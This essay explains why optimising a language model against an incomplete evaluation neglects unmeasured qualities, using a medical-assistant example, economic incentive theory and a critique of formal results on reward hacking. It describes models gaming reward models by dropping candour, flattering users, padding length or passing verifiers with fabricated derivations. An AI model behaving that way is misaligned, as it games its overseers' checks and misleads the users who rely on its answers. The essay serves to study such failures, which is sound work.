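# Predicting which qualities an evaluation misses, and why optimisation exploits them

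## Evaluations, quality dimensions and proxies

An evaluation is a procedure that turns a piece of work into a score. Examiners mark essays, inspectors rate nursing homes, and AI companies grade the answers of their language models (programs that produce text in reply to a question or an instruction). Nearly all work can be good or bad in more ways than a score measures. This does little harm until pay, promotion or the training of a model depends on the score. Behaviour then shifts towards whatever raises the score, and the qualities it leaves out tend to suffer. Economists, specialists in educational testing and machine-learning researchers have all described this problem, mostly in different terms. A more practical question is whether someone can examine an evaluation beforehand and predict which qualities will suffer.

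### A medical assistant as an example

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers medical questions. The company wants the answers to be accurate, complete, suited in tone to a worried reader, and candid about what the assistant does not know. Its evaluation gives points for accuracy, completeness and tone, but not for candour, perhaps because nobody found a good way to score it.

These four ways an answer can be better or worse are *quality dimensions*. The *true objective* is what the company wants across all four together, and the *proxy* is the score it optimises instead. A dimension's *coverage* is how strongly and accurately the score responds to changes in it. Candour has no coverage here, so it is an *under-covered* dimension.

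In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The right advice depends on the type of tablet, which the user has not given. In answer A, the assistant assumes a common type without saying so, gives thorough advice for it and ends with a stock line about consulting a doctor. In answer B, it gives slightly less advice but explains that the right advice depends on the type of tablet and that it cannot tell which one the user takes. Out of 5 points for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 2 for tone, A scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 and B scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. If candour is worth 4 points to the company and only B shows any, the true values are 9 for A and 12 for B.

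So the proxy ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified when it fails to rank responses in the same order as the true objective would. A proxy that gets the size of every score wrong can still pick the right answer if it keeps that order.

The company could include a criterion for candour and still get the order wrong. It could give the criterion only half a point, or give it its full 4 points but have a checker award them for any cautionary line. Both A's stock ending and B's explanation would satisfy that checker.

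| How the score treats candour | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the company would wish (4 points, for real candour) | 9 | 12 | B |
| Absent | 9 | 8 | A |
| Weighted too lightly (half a point) | 9 | 8.5 | A |
| Measured badly (4 points for any cautionary line) | 13 | 12 | A |

All three faults also occur outside AI. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, illustrates a missing dimension with a university department that maximises its publication count, which does not measure how original or significant the papers are. Teaching is a dimension that can get too little weight. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, observes that universities do reward good teaching, but with a few awards that carry little money, while research and publications bring nearly all the other rewards.

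Kerr also gives an example of bad measurement, in which an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid them too little but mostly kept quiet when it paid too much, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" This kind of gap is probably the hardest to notice, because anyone who checks the company's list of things to measure will find accuracy on it.

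### How a score shapes a language model

The company can use its score in several ways. One is to train the assistant against a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developers fit a second model to those choices. This reward model gives each answer a single number *r*, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Since this can carry the assistant a long way from where it began, developers subtract a penalty for distance. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training looks for

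$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the *policy* (the model in training, seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt) and π_ref the policy before training. The *KL divergence* D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. The penalty applies to every change in the policy, whichever quality the change affects, so it slows a loss of candour but doesn't protect candour in particular. Wang and colleagues also name authoritative tone and formatting as features that reliably won human approval and that training then exploits. If an assistant ought to admit ignorance, rewarding it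 for sounding authoritative is worse than leaving a criterion out.

*Best-of-n* selection leaves the model unchanged. The assistant writes *n* answers to one question, the proxy scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the assistant writes the two ibuprofen answers, the user gets A. A larger *n* gives more answers to select from, but the effect grows slowly. The KL divergence between selected answers and ordinary ones is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64. Selection is limited to answers the model already writes, whereas training can make a once-rare kind of answer normal.

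A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, such as "names the risk to the kidneys" or "suggests another painkiller". A *verifier*, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, and training or selection can use it like a reward model's score. Anyone can read a rubric and see that candour is missing, but the verifier can fail in ways that are harder to see. When the verifier is a language model, as Wang and colleagues point out, the reward has the same blind spots as that model. When it is a program that checks a final answer, a sound derivation and a fabricated one can earn the same reward.

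*Optimisation pressure* is how far training or selection has pushed behaviour towards higher proxy scores. *Gaming*, which machine-learning researchers usually call reward hacking, means raising the proxy score without a matching gain in the true objective. The assistant doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. In the example above, gaming happens if someone simply keeps the answer with the higher score.

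### Where the idea comes from

Four authors usually get the credit for the general idea, and they did not all claim the same thing.

Kerr claimed that people find out which activities bring rewards and then do those (or pretend to), often to the near exclusion of everything else. One of the common management follies he lists is very similar to the medical assistant case. Firms hope staff will be candid and report bad news early, but reward them for reporting good news, true or not, and for agreeing with the boss. Economists later formalised the idea in the multitask model of incentives. Kerr's own evidence was mostly a series of cases, and he recalls adding some data as part of a compromise with the journal's reviewers. He also acknowledged that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work regardless of the reward system, in which case the person who sets the rewards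 is "only a fortunate bystander".

The economist Charles Goodhart's claim, also from 1975, was about statistical relationships. At the Bank of England he had estimated how much money people would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but held for a narrower measure. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts that much the same happened in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart wrote in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia that a statistical regularity collapses when a government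 relies on it for control.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, evidently also by Goodhart, describes the remark as a throwaway line based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. It adds that authorities want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. People who quote the law tend to omit this point.

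The American social scientist Donald Campbell (1979) argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more weight people give a social indicator when making decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more that pressure distorts the activity behind it. In one of his cases, a teaching scheme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured what the pupils knew, and lesson time went into something of little use to them. Campbell thought the same kind of test could be a valuable indicator when ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. He took his evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

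The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hoskin (1996) had already used nearly the same words, and the name "Goodhart's law", in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*. Strathern was thinking of examinations, where results distinguish less well between candidates once everyone is expected to do well. Her claim is about how much information the results provide, and it could be true even if every candidate had honestly learned more.

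Her sentence is too strong if taken literally. The blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Places where people wash their hands more have less infectious disease, and the correlation still holds even though governments have promoted hand-washing for that reason. This is probably because hand-washing prevents infection whatever the motive. Teaching the answers to a test, by contrast, raises scores without teaching the subject. Whether a measure stays useful as a target therefore depends largely on whether the easiest way to raise it also produces what people want from it.

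Educational testing has more exact terms for the flaws a measure can have before anyone tries to exploit it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two threats to the meaning of a score. *Construct under-representation* means that the assessment omits important parts of what it should measure (the "construct"). *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, poor readers who know their history lose marks on a history test written in difficult prose, and stray clues in the questions let some candidates score well without knowing the subject. Messick held that all assessments have both problems.

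The medical evaluation under-represents candour. If longer or more confident answers score higher regardless of their content, it also has construct-irrelevant variance. Together, these faults let the assistant become less candid without losing points, and easily gain points by giving longer or more confident answers instead. Messick cautions that what counts as irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Evaluators therefore need to say what an evaluation should measure before they can identify a gap in it.

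### Three separate claims

People who warn about a flawed evaluation often run three claims together.

The weakest claim is that a gap exists because the score under-covers candour. This claim is only about the evaluation, so someone can check it without training a model. They can rewrite an answer to be more candid, keep the rest the same, and see whether the score changes.

A stronger claim is that optimisation will shift the assistant's behaviour away from candour, which the evaluation doesn't measure, and towards what earns points. This requires some competition between the two, for instance because a sentence about uncertainty takes the place of a sentence of advice. It also requires enough optimisation pressure. If candour doesn't lower the score, or if a heavy KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, the gap in the evaluation may have no effect.

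The strongest claim, that the quality ends up worse than before optimisation, does not follow from the other two. An assistant that showed almost no candour at the start has little to lose. Training that improves its medical knowledge might also help it recognise the limits of that knowledge, so that its candour rises a little even though the score does not reward it.

A loss in one dimension also need not be a loss overall. Neth illustrates this with a small model in which there are two goods, *x* and *y*, and the true objective is their sum. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, and neither good can fall below zero. The best attainable point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is *x* alone, maximising it ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, wherever the process begins. When both goods start at 3, the total drops from 6 to 4.25, but when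 both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though *y* falls to zero in both cases.

The literature's vocabulary blurs these differences. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that maximise the proxy while the true objective gets worse, but other writers use the term for any gain in the score without a matching gain in quality. To show that candour fell, a researcher has to measure it before and after optimisation, using a measure other than the score that left it out.

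## Why effort leaves what is not measured

The contractors whom Campbell described in Texarkana had limited lesson hours, so time spent on the test answers was lost to other teaching. The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) later built a general model of this kind of competition in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, even where employers have good measures of output. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so a reward for one also changes how much attention the worker gives to the others.

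### Tasks that compete for effort

In their model, an employer (the *principal*) hires a worker (the *agent*), who decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer benefits from the effort but cannot see it. The employer sees only a set of measurements, in the simplest case one per task, each equal to the effort on that task plus random noise. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The agent adds effort to a task until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort. An unmeasured task has a rate of zero, so the agent does only as much of it as he or she would do without pay.

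Their main example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and higher-order thinking, which the test misses. They assume that teachers will teach some thinking without extra pay. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, the effect depends on whether work on basic skills makes it harder or easier to teach thinking as well. If both take up the same lesson hours, teaching thinking becomes harder, and the teacher does less of it. But if pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to reason, the bonus produces more of both. So the model predicts that effort will leave an unmeasured task if it is a *substitute* for the measured one, meaning that doing more of one makes the other harder.

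For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher changes the effort on thinking by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. Here *C*₁₂ is how much work on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching thinking, and *C*₂₂ is how fast that marginal cost rises as the teacher does more of it. The best bonus rate for basic skills is then

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+\rho\,\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

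*B*₁ is the school's gain from a little more basic skills, and *B*₂ is its gain from a little more thinking. The numerator is the value of the extra basic skills minus the value of the thinking they displace. The denominator grows with the noise in the test, σ₁², and with the teacher's dislike of risk, ρ, because the bonus depends partly on luck and the school has to compensate the teacher for that risk.

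Even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, the best rate of pay for scores can be low, zero or negative. With a perfect test, the denominator is 1. Suppose also that a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school. If a unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking, the best rate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the school should pay only half of what basic skills are worth to it. If it displaces a full unit, the best rate is zero. If it displaces half a unit but thinking is worth three times as much, the best rate is 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5, so the school should penalise high scores.

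### Why weak incentives can be best

Holmström and Milgrom give a more extreme result about home improvements. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time, but has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor gives these no attention, that his costs depend only on his total hours, and that he enjoys the work enough to put in some hours without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all his attention to punctuality, because only hours spent on it earn anything extra, and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed fee, he does not care how he divides his hours, so he is willing to divide them as the homeowner prefers. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

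That conclusion depends on the contractor doing decent work without a bonus. A contractor who worked only for a bonus would do nothing for a fixed fee. Attention also switches suddenly and completely because the contractor is assumed to find an hour on either task equally hard. The teacher formula is a better guide to ordinary cases, where the best incentive is usually weaker than it would be for a single task but not zero.

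Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can pay for it using whatever poor measure exists, or reduce the reward for tasks that compete with it. Reducing the reward also has a drawback, since people on a fixed wage tend to show less initiative overall. Employers therefore often add rules, such as set office hours or a ban on outside work, to limit what else workers can spend their time on.

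Some of the evidence in the 1991 article comes from Anderson and Schmittlein's study of why electronics firms sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each salesperson's sales. The independent representatives worked entirely on commission, while the employees had fixed wages. This fits the model, but it is evidence about which contracts firms choose and doesn't show directly that salespeople on commission neglected the rest of their work.

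### Measures that reward the wrong thing

In the teacher example, the test measures one task well and the other not at all. A measure can also go wrong by responding to things the employer does not want. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) found that contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort when the agent's pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, even if the agent does not mind risk. How badly they fail depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) distinguishes a performance measure's riskiness from its distortion. A measure can be free of noise and still be badly distorted.

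In an example from Holmström's lecture, only useful work *e*₁ has value to the employer, but the measure is *x* = *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is manipulation that raises the measure and achieves nothing else. The lecture leaves the cost of effort general. If it is half the sum of the squared efforts, an agent with bonus rate α chooses *e*₁ = *e*₂ = α, and the combined gain to employer and agent, the value of the work minus the cost of effort, is α − α². Without manipulation, the best rate would be α = 1, which would yield 0.5. With manipulation, that rate yields nothing, because the cost of all the effort cancels the value of the useful work. The best rate is then α = 0.5, which yields 0.25.

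The loss depends on the angle between the true objective and the measure. The objective points in the direction (1, 0), since only useful work counts, and the measure points in the direction (1, 1), so the angle is 45 degrees. With this cost function, the best contract achieves a fraction of the ideal gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle, which here is one half. The fraction falls from one when the directions match to zero when they are at right angles.

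The lecture applies this to the American bank Wells Fargo, which gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell existing customers more products. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts customers had not asked for. These accounts raised measured sales but earned the bank only about $2.6 million, according to a figure Holmström cites. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost it far more.

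### From employees to AI agents

A reward model or rubric affects a language model much as a bonus affects an employee. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) drew this parallel early on, with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its designer thinks of this as one task, but it is at least two, because the robot also has to avoid harming the people in the break room. In driving, a designer can reasonably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward making room for other drivers.

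Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the parallel into a theorem. Four of their axioms matter here:

1. The quality of an output has *N* dimensions, with *N* at least 2.
2. The evaluation reduces these to *K* dimensions, and *K* is smaller than *N*.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort *B* to divide between the dimensions.

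(A further axiom serves their separate argument that tools make the problem worse, and they add some conjectures about agents that degrade their own evaluators.)

Wang and Huang take a language model's "effort" to be finite computation, such as the limited number of tokens in an answer. They claim only that the model behaves as if it were dividing up a budget, not that it does so consciously.

Wang and Huang chose axioms that no alignment researcher should want to deny, but the theorem also needs assumptions that are easier to dispute. They let each dimension have its own effort *e*ᵢ, which produces quality *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) with diminishing returns. The true objective gives dimension *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a positive weight *r*ᵢ. The agent then behaves as if it were maximising total quality under these *effective weights*:

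$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures dimension } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. At λ = 0 the agent pursues the true objective of its own accord, and at λ = 1 it cares only about its score. The term (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ corresponds to the teacher's willingness to teach thinking without a bonus. This is a generous assumption, because it implies that the agent weighs whatever the score doesn't determine exactly as the principal would.

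Next they define the *weight ratio* of a dimension as its effective weight divided by its true weight:

$$D_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{w_i}$$

Wang and Huang call *D* the "distortion index", and low values mean neglect. Every unmeasured dimension has *D* = 1 − λ, and every measured one has a higher value because λ*r*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ is added. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the same name for a measure with a different formula, in which high values mean neglect.

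### Why the lowest ratio loses effort

The proof depends on a lemma about two agents with the same budget. The first uses the true weights, so it finds the best allocation. The second uses the effective weights. By the lemma, the second agent puts less effort than the first into the dimension with the lowest ratio of effective to true weight.

An agent that divides its effort well must get the same return from the last unit of effort in every dimension. Otherwise, it could do better by moving a unit from a dimension with a low return to one with a high return. So *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ) has the same value μ in every dimension for the ideal agent, and $\tilde w_i g_i'(e_i)$ has a common value μ* for the agent with effective weights.

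Suppose, contrary to the lemma, that the dimension with the lowest weight ratio (call it candour) gets more effort than in the best allocation. Because returns diminish, the last unit of effort spent on candour then yields less than it does for the ideal agent, which requires μ* to be smaller than μ multiplied by candour's weight ratio. Every other dimension has a ratio at least as high, so μ* is also smaller than μ multiplied by that dimension's ratio. The last unit of effort therefore yields less in every dimension than it does for the ideal agent, which means every dimension gets more effort than in the best allocation. This is impossible because both agents have the same budget.

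A strict loss does not require all dimensions to turn effort into quality in the same way, although Wang and Huang's statement of the lemma guarantees one only under that condition. If candour got exactly its ideal effort, no other dimension could get less than its ideal amount, and any dimension with a higher ratio would get more, so total effort would again exceed the budget.

It follows that unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they should, so the agent's allocation differs from the best one and total true quality is lower than it could be (Wang and Huang's Proposition 1). There is a small exception when the first unit of effort on a dimension has only a limited return. Even an ideal agent may then spend nothing on that dimension, so the two allocations can coincide and no quality is lost. Wang and Huang's proof does not cover this case, but the exception does not affect the example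 below, where some effort on every dimension is always worthwhile.

### A worked example

Suppose quality has four dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and the evaluation measures three of them with a reward weight of 0.9. Let λ be 0.8. Quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 1.

The effective weight is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92 for each measured dimension and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the unmeasured fourth. With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. The squares are 0.8464 for each of the three measured dimensions and 0.04 for the fourth, which sum to 2.5792. Each measured dimension therefore gets 0.8464/2.5792, or 32.8% of the effort, and the fourth gets 1.6%. In the best allocation, each of the four dimensions would get 25%.

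The agent's allocation has higher measured quality than the best allocation (1.72 compared with 1.50) but lower total quality (1.84 compared with 2.00), because quality in the unmeasured fourth dimension is 0.12 instead of 0.50. Anyone who looked only at the evaluation would conclude that the agent's allocation was better.

The same calculation for other values of λ shows what extra pressure buys:

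| λ | Effort on each measured dimension | Effort on the fourth | Measured quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 1.66 | 1.95 |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 1.6% | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0% | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases measured quality by about 0.16 and lowers total quality by 0.05. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 increases measured quality by only 0.01 and lowers total quality by 0.11. The last improvements in the score lose by far the most total quality for their size, which is again an argument for weak incentives. But the table doesn't show the main drawback of weak incentives, because it holds the budget constant. An employee with weaker incentives may do less work in total, and a model with less training may be less capable.

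### What the weight ratio can predict

Wang and Huang present *D* as a measure that developers can compute before they deploy a model. If developers can inspect the reward model's internals, they can calculate *r*ᵢ, which is how strongly the reward responds to each dimension. They can ask experts or users for the true weights. The most specific prediction in Corollary 1 of the paper is that, when every dimension turns effort into quality in the same way, a measured dimension gets too much effort if *D* is above 1 and too little if *D* is below 1.

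The worked example contradicts the corollary. All three measured dimensions have *D* = 0.92, so the corollary predicts that they get too little effort, but they get 32.8% each, well above the ideal 25%. The corollary treats each dimension separately and doesn't account for their competition for a shared budget. The fourth dimension loses nearly all of its effort, which goes to the other three.

The correct dividing line is a kind of average of the *D* values. A dimension gets too much effort when its *D* is above μ*/μ, a number that always lies between the lowest and highest *D*. With square-root production it is

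$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j w_j^2 D_j^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

which is about 0.80 in the example. The measured dimensions lie above this line and the fourth, at 0.20, lies far below it. The mistake can also go the other way. Change the three reward weights to 3, 3 and 1.1, and the dimension with weight 1.1 has *D* = 1.08. The corollary predicts that it gets too much effort. It gets 7.9%, because the evaluation rewards two of its competitors so much more.

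A threshold of 1 is also a problem because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If developers double every reward and the KL penalty, they get the same trained policy. In the example, this raises the reward weights from 0.9 to 1.8. If the agent behaves as before, the λ that describes its behaviour must fall from 0.8 to two thirds. The effective weights are now 1.53 and 0.33, in the same proportion as 0.92 and 0.20, so the effort shares are still 32.8% and 1.6%. Yet *D* for the measured dimensions has risen from 0.92 to 1.53, so the same effort that counted as too little under the corollary now counts as too much.

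Developers could rescale the rewards so that the reward weights and the true weights have the same sum. The average *D*, weighted by the true weights, would then be 1. This makes the numbers easier to compare, but the dividing line in the example would be about 1.09, so a dimension with a *D* of 1.05 would still fall below the line despite being above average.

Corollary 1 also states that a dimension with a higher *D* gets more effort than one with a lower *D*. This holds if all the true weights are equal, which the proof assumes but doesn't list as a condition. Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 3 and a reward weight of 1.125, while tone has a true weight of 1 and a reward weight of 0.9. With λ = 0.8, *D* is 0.50 for accuracy and 0.92 for tone. Accuracy still gets about 2.7 times as much effort as tone because its true weight is three times as large. In the best allocation it would get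 nine times as much. So *D* ranks dimensions by the effort they get relative to the effort they should get, which is probably the more useful ranking for a developer looking for neglected dimensions.

Since *D* equals 1 − λ plus λ times *r*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ, the dimensions rank in the same order for any value of λ above zero. Developers can therefore compare *r*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ to find which dimensions are most at risk, without knowing λ. This helps because λ is hard to know in advance. Wang and Huang would estimate it by comparing how an agent behaves with and without the evaluation, which requires an agent that has already learned to respond to the evaluation. Developers still need λ to predict how severe the neglect will be.

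The paper contains no experiment, and Wang and Huang list empirical validation as future work. The paper's two examples of successful prediction are flattery (the reward model overvalues user satisfaction relative to accuracy) and excessive length. Both were well known before anyone computed a weight ratio.

### Whether one score is enough

The paper's title and its first axiom about evaluation suggest that distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer outputs than quality has dimensions. Wang and Huang apply this even to a sophisticated reward model that reads a whole answer and gives it a single score. In their view, such a model has *K* = 1, however many qualities affect the score, and loses the most information. The agent can improve in only one direction, and every other direction is uncontrolled.

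But suppose the one number is the sum of the four qualities in the worked example, which is the true objective. Then *K* is 1 and *N* is 4, as the axiom allows, yet there is no distortion. The reward weight of every dimension equals its true weight, so the effective weights do too, and the agent spends 25% on each. The four qualities can't be worked out from their sum, but the agent only needs to know which changes make the answer better overall, and the sum is enough for that. A small change at right angles to the direction that raises the sum fastest barely affects total true quality, so leaving it out of the score does no harm.

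This counterexample does not refute the theorem because the formula for the effective weights adds an assumption to the axiom, namely that an evaluation with *K* outputs responds to only *K* of the dimensions. A weighted sum violates this assumption because it has one output but responds to all the dimensions.

Having as many outputs as dimensions is not enough either. Suppose the evaluation in the worked example did measure the fourth dimension, with a weight of 0.05. *K* would then equal *N* and the theorem would no longer apply, but the fourth dimension would still get only 2.2% of the effort, compared with 1.6% when it was not measured. Counting dimensions is also unreliable, because *N* depends on how finely someone divides up quality, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. The distortion depends on which dimensions the score responds to, and how strongly compared with their true weights. Baker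 makes this point about the relationship between a measure and an objective, and the angle in Holmström's example expresses it exactly.

The paper's pessimistic conclusion is still largely justified in practice. Nobody has a score that equals the true objective for medical advice, and a reward model trained on human ratings will respond weakly to whatever the raters could not see. But the amount of distortion depends on the particular score, so developers can reduce it by correcting the score's weights, even without an evaluation that reports every dimension separately.

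A score that equals the true objective is not always the best one to train on. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) studied a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and judged its results by a standard that treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The model did better by this standard when they trained it with equal penalties and adjusted its predictions afterwards than when they penalised missed cases 99 times as heavily in training. This was true in every run and at every stage of training, and they found the same effect in a second task, classifying ordinary images. Their explanation is that the heavy penalty pushes the model to predict pneumonia almost regardless of the image, so it gains less from learning to tell the cases apart. The multitask argument, which is about how an agent divides its effort among things it can already do,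 does little to explain how a score affects what the agent learns.

### Neglect compared with what

Wang and Huang assume that each unit of effort improves only one dimension. They recognise that effort on a measured dimension may also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They claim, without proof, that this reduces neglect of the unmeasured dimension but does not remove it unless the two dimensions are perfectly correlated. This is not true in general. If an evaluation rewards accuracy too much, and work on accuracy greatly improves coherence, coherence can end up above its ideal level even though nobody measures it. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for this, because whether rewarding one task draws effort away from another depends on the costs of effort.

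Where the theorem does apply, it compares the agent with an ideal agent that has the same budget, not with the same model before training. Proposition 1 can therefore hold whether training raised or lowered quality in the neglected dimension. In the worked example, the fourth dimension has a quality of 0.12 instead of the ideal 0.50. Suppose that before training the model was much weaker and divided a budget of 0.04 equally, spending 0.01 on each dimension for a quality of 0.10. Training then raised the neglected dimension from 0.10 to 0.12, even though the model now gives it less than a fifteenth of its ideal share. A model that had started close to the ideal would have lost three quarters of its quality in that dimension.

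## When neglect becomes damage

A neglected quality can still improve, so anyone who predicts damage has to name a baseline and explain why the quality would fall below it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls performance detrimental when it is worse than what people would have had without deploying any agent. It reserves "catastrophic" for much larger losses, so a robot's performance is detrimental but not catastrophic if it knocks over a vase. For a language model, the natural baseline is the same model before the optimisation in question.

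### When further optimisation must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, looked for conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to end badly. In their model, the state of the world, *s*, has *L* attributes, and people's true objective *U* rises with each of them. A robot's proxy depends on only *J* < *L* of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. All the attributes share a resource constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once the robot has used up the resources, it can only increase one attribute by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

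Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one the objective includes. They note that this is unsurprising and may not even be a bad outcome.

Under the second theorem, true utility ends up below any chosen level, however low, if the robot increases the proxy as far as possible and two conditions hold. First, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute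 must have a low enough minimum.

Lowering the floor changes the outcome in Neth's model of two goods, where the true objective is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* alone. If both goods start at 2, for a total of 4, the results are:

| Lowest possible *y* | Final *x* | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |

A floor of −1 is already low enough to leave people worse off than at the start, and lower floors can make the loss arbitrarily large. The robot gains almost nothing from the last reductions in *y*, but it makes them anyway because it incurs no penalty for doing so.

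Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Fully optimising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement brings both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. The four then total 14.1, compared with the ideal of 20, when each is at 5. This is a loss if the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the others at 7, a total of 16, but a gain if all four start at 2, a total of 8.

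This example doesn't quite meet the conditions of the second theorem, although the paper presents it as doing so. Pushing diversity below zero increases its square, which uses up resources instead of freeing them. The robot therefore stops at zero, and the loss is limited however low the floors are.

### Which conditions fail in practice

One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, took its theorem to mean roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad region exists. The meta-review reported doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings, and several of the assumptions do often fail.

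Many qualities can be missing entirely with tolerable results. A medical answer with no candour loses only the value of candour, but one that expresses unwarranted certainty is worse, because it may lead a patient to take the wrong tablet. The qualities an evaluation omits therefore deserve most attention when neglecting them can lead to active harm.

The resource constraint may also be slack at first. A weak model can become both more accurate and more candid, so the trade-off begins only once the easy improvements run out. Developers usually stop long before maximising the proxy score, and they can change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the proxy values its own attributes correctly and the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, every proxy gain is also a true gain.

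They also consider a robot that sacrifices omitted attributes only when this frees resources for attributes in the proxy. Small steps by this robot increase true value if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra true value gained per extra unit of resources put into an attribute. Sensitivity usually falls as the robot improves those attributes, and at some point the omitted ones have higher sensitivity. A list of criteria that was right at the start of training can therefore become wrong even if nobody changes it.

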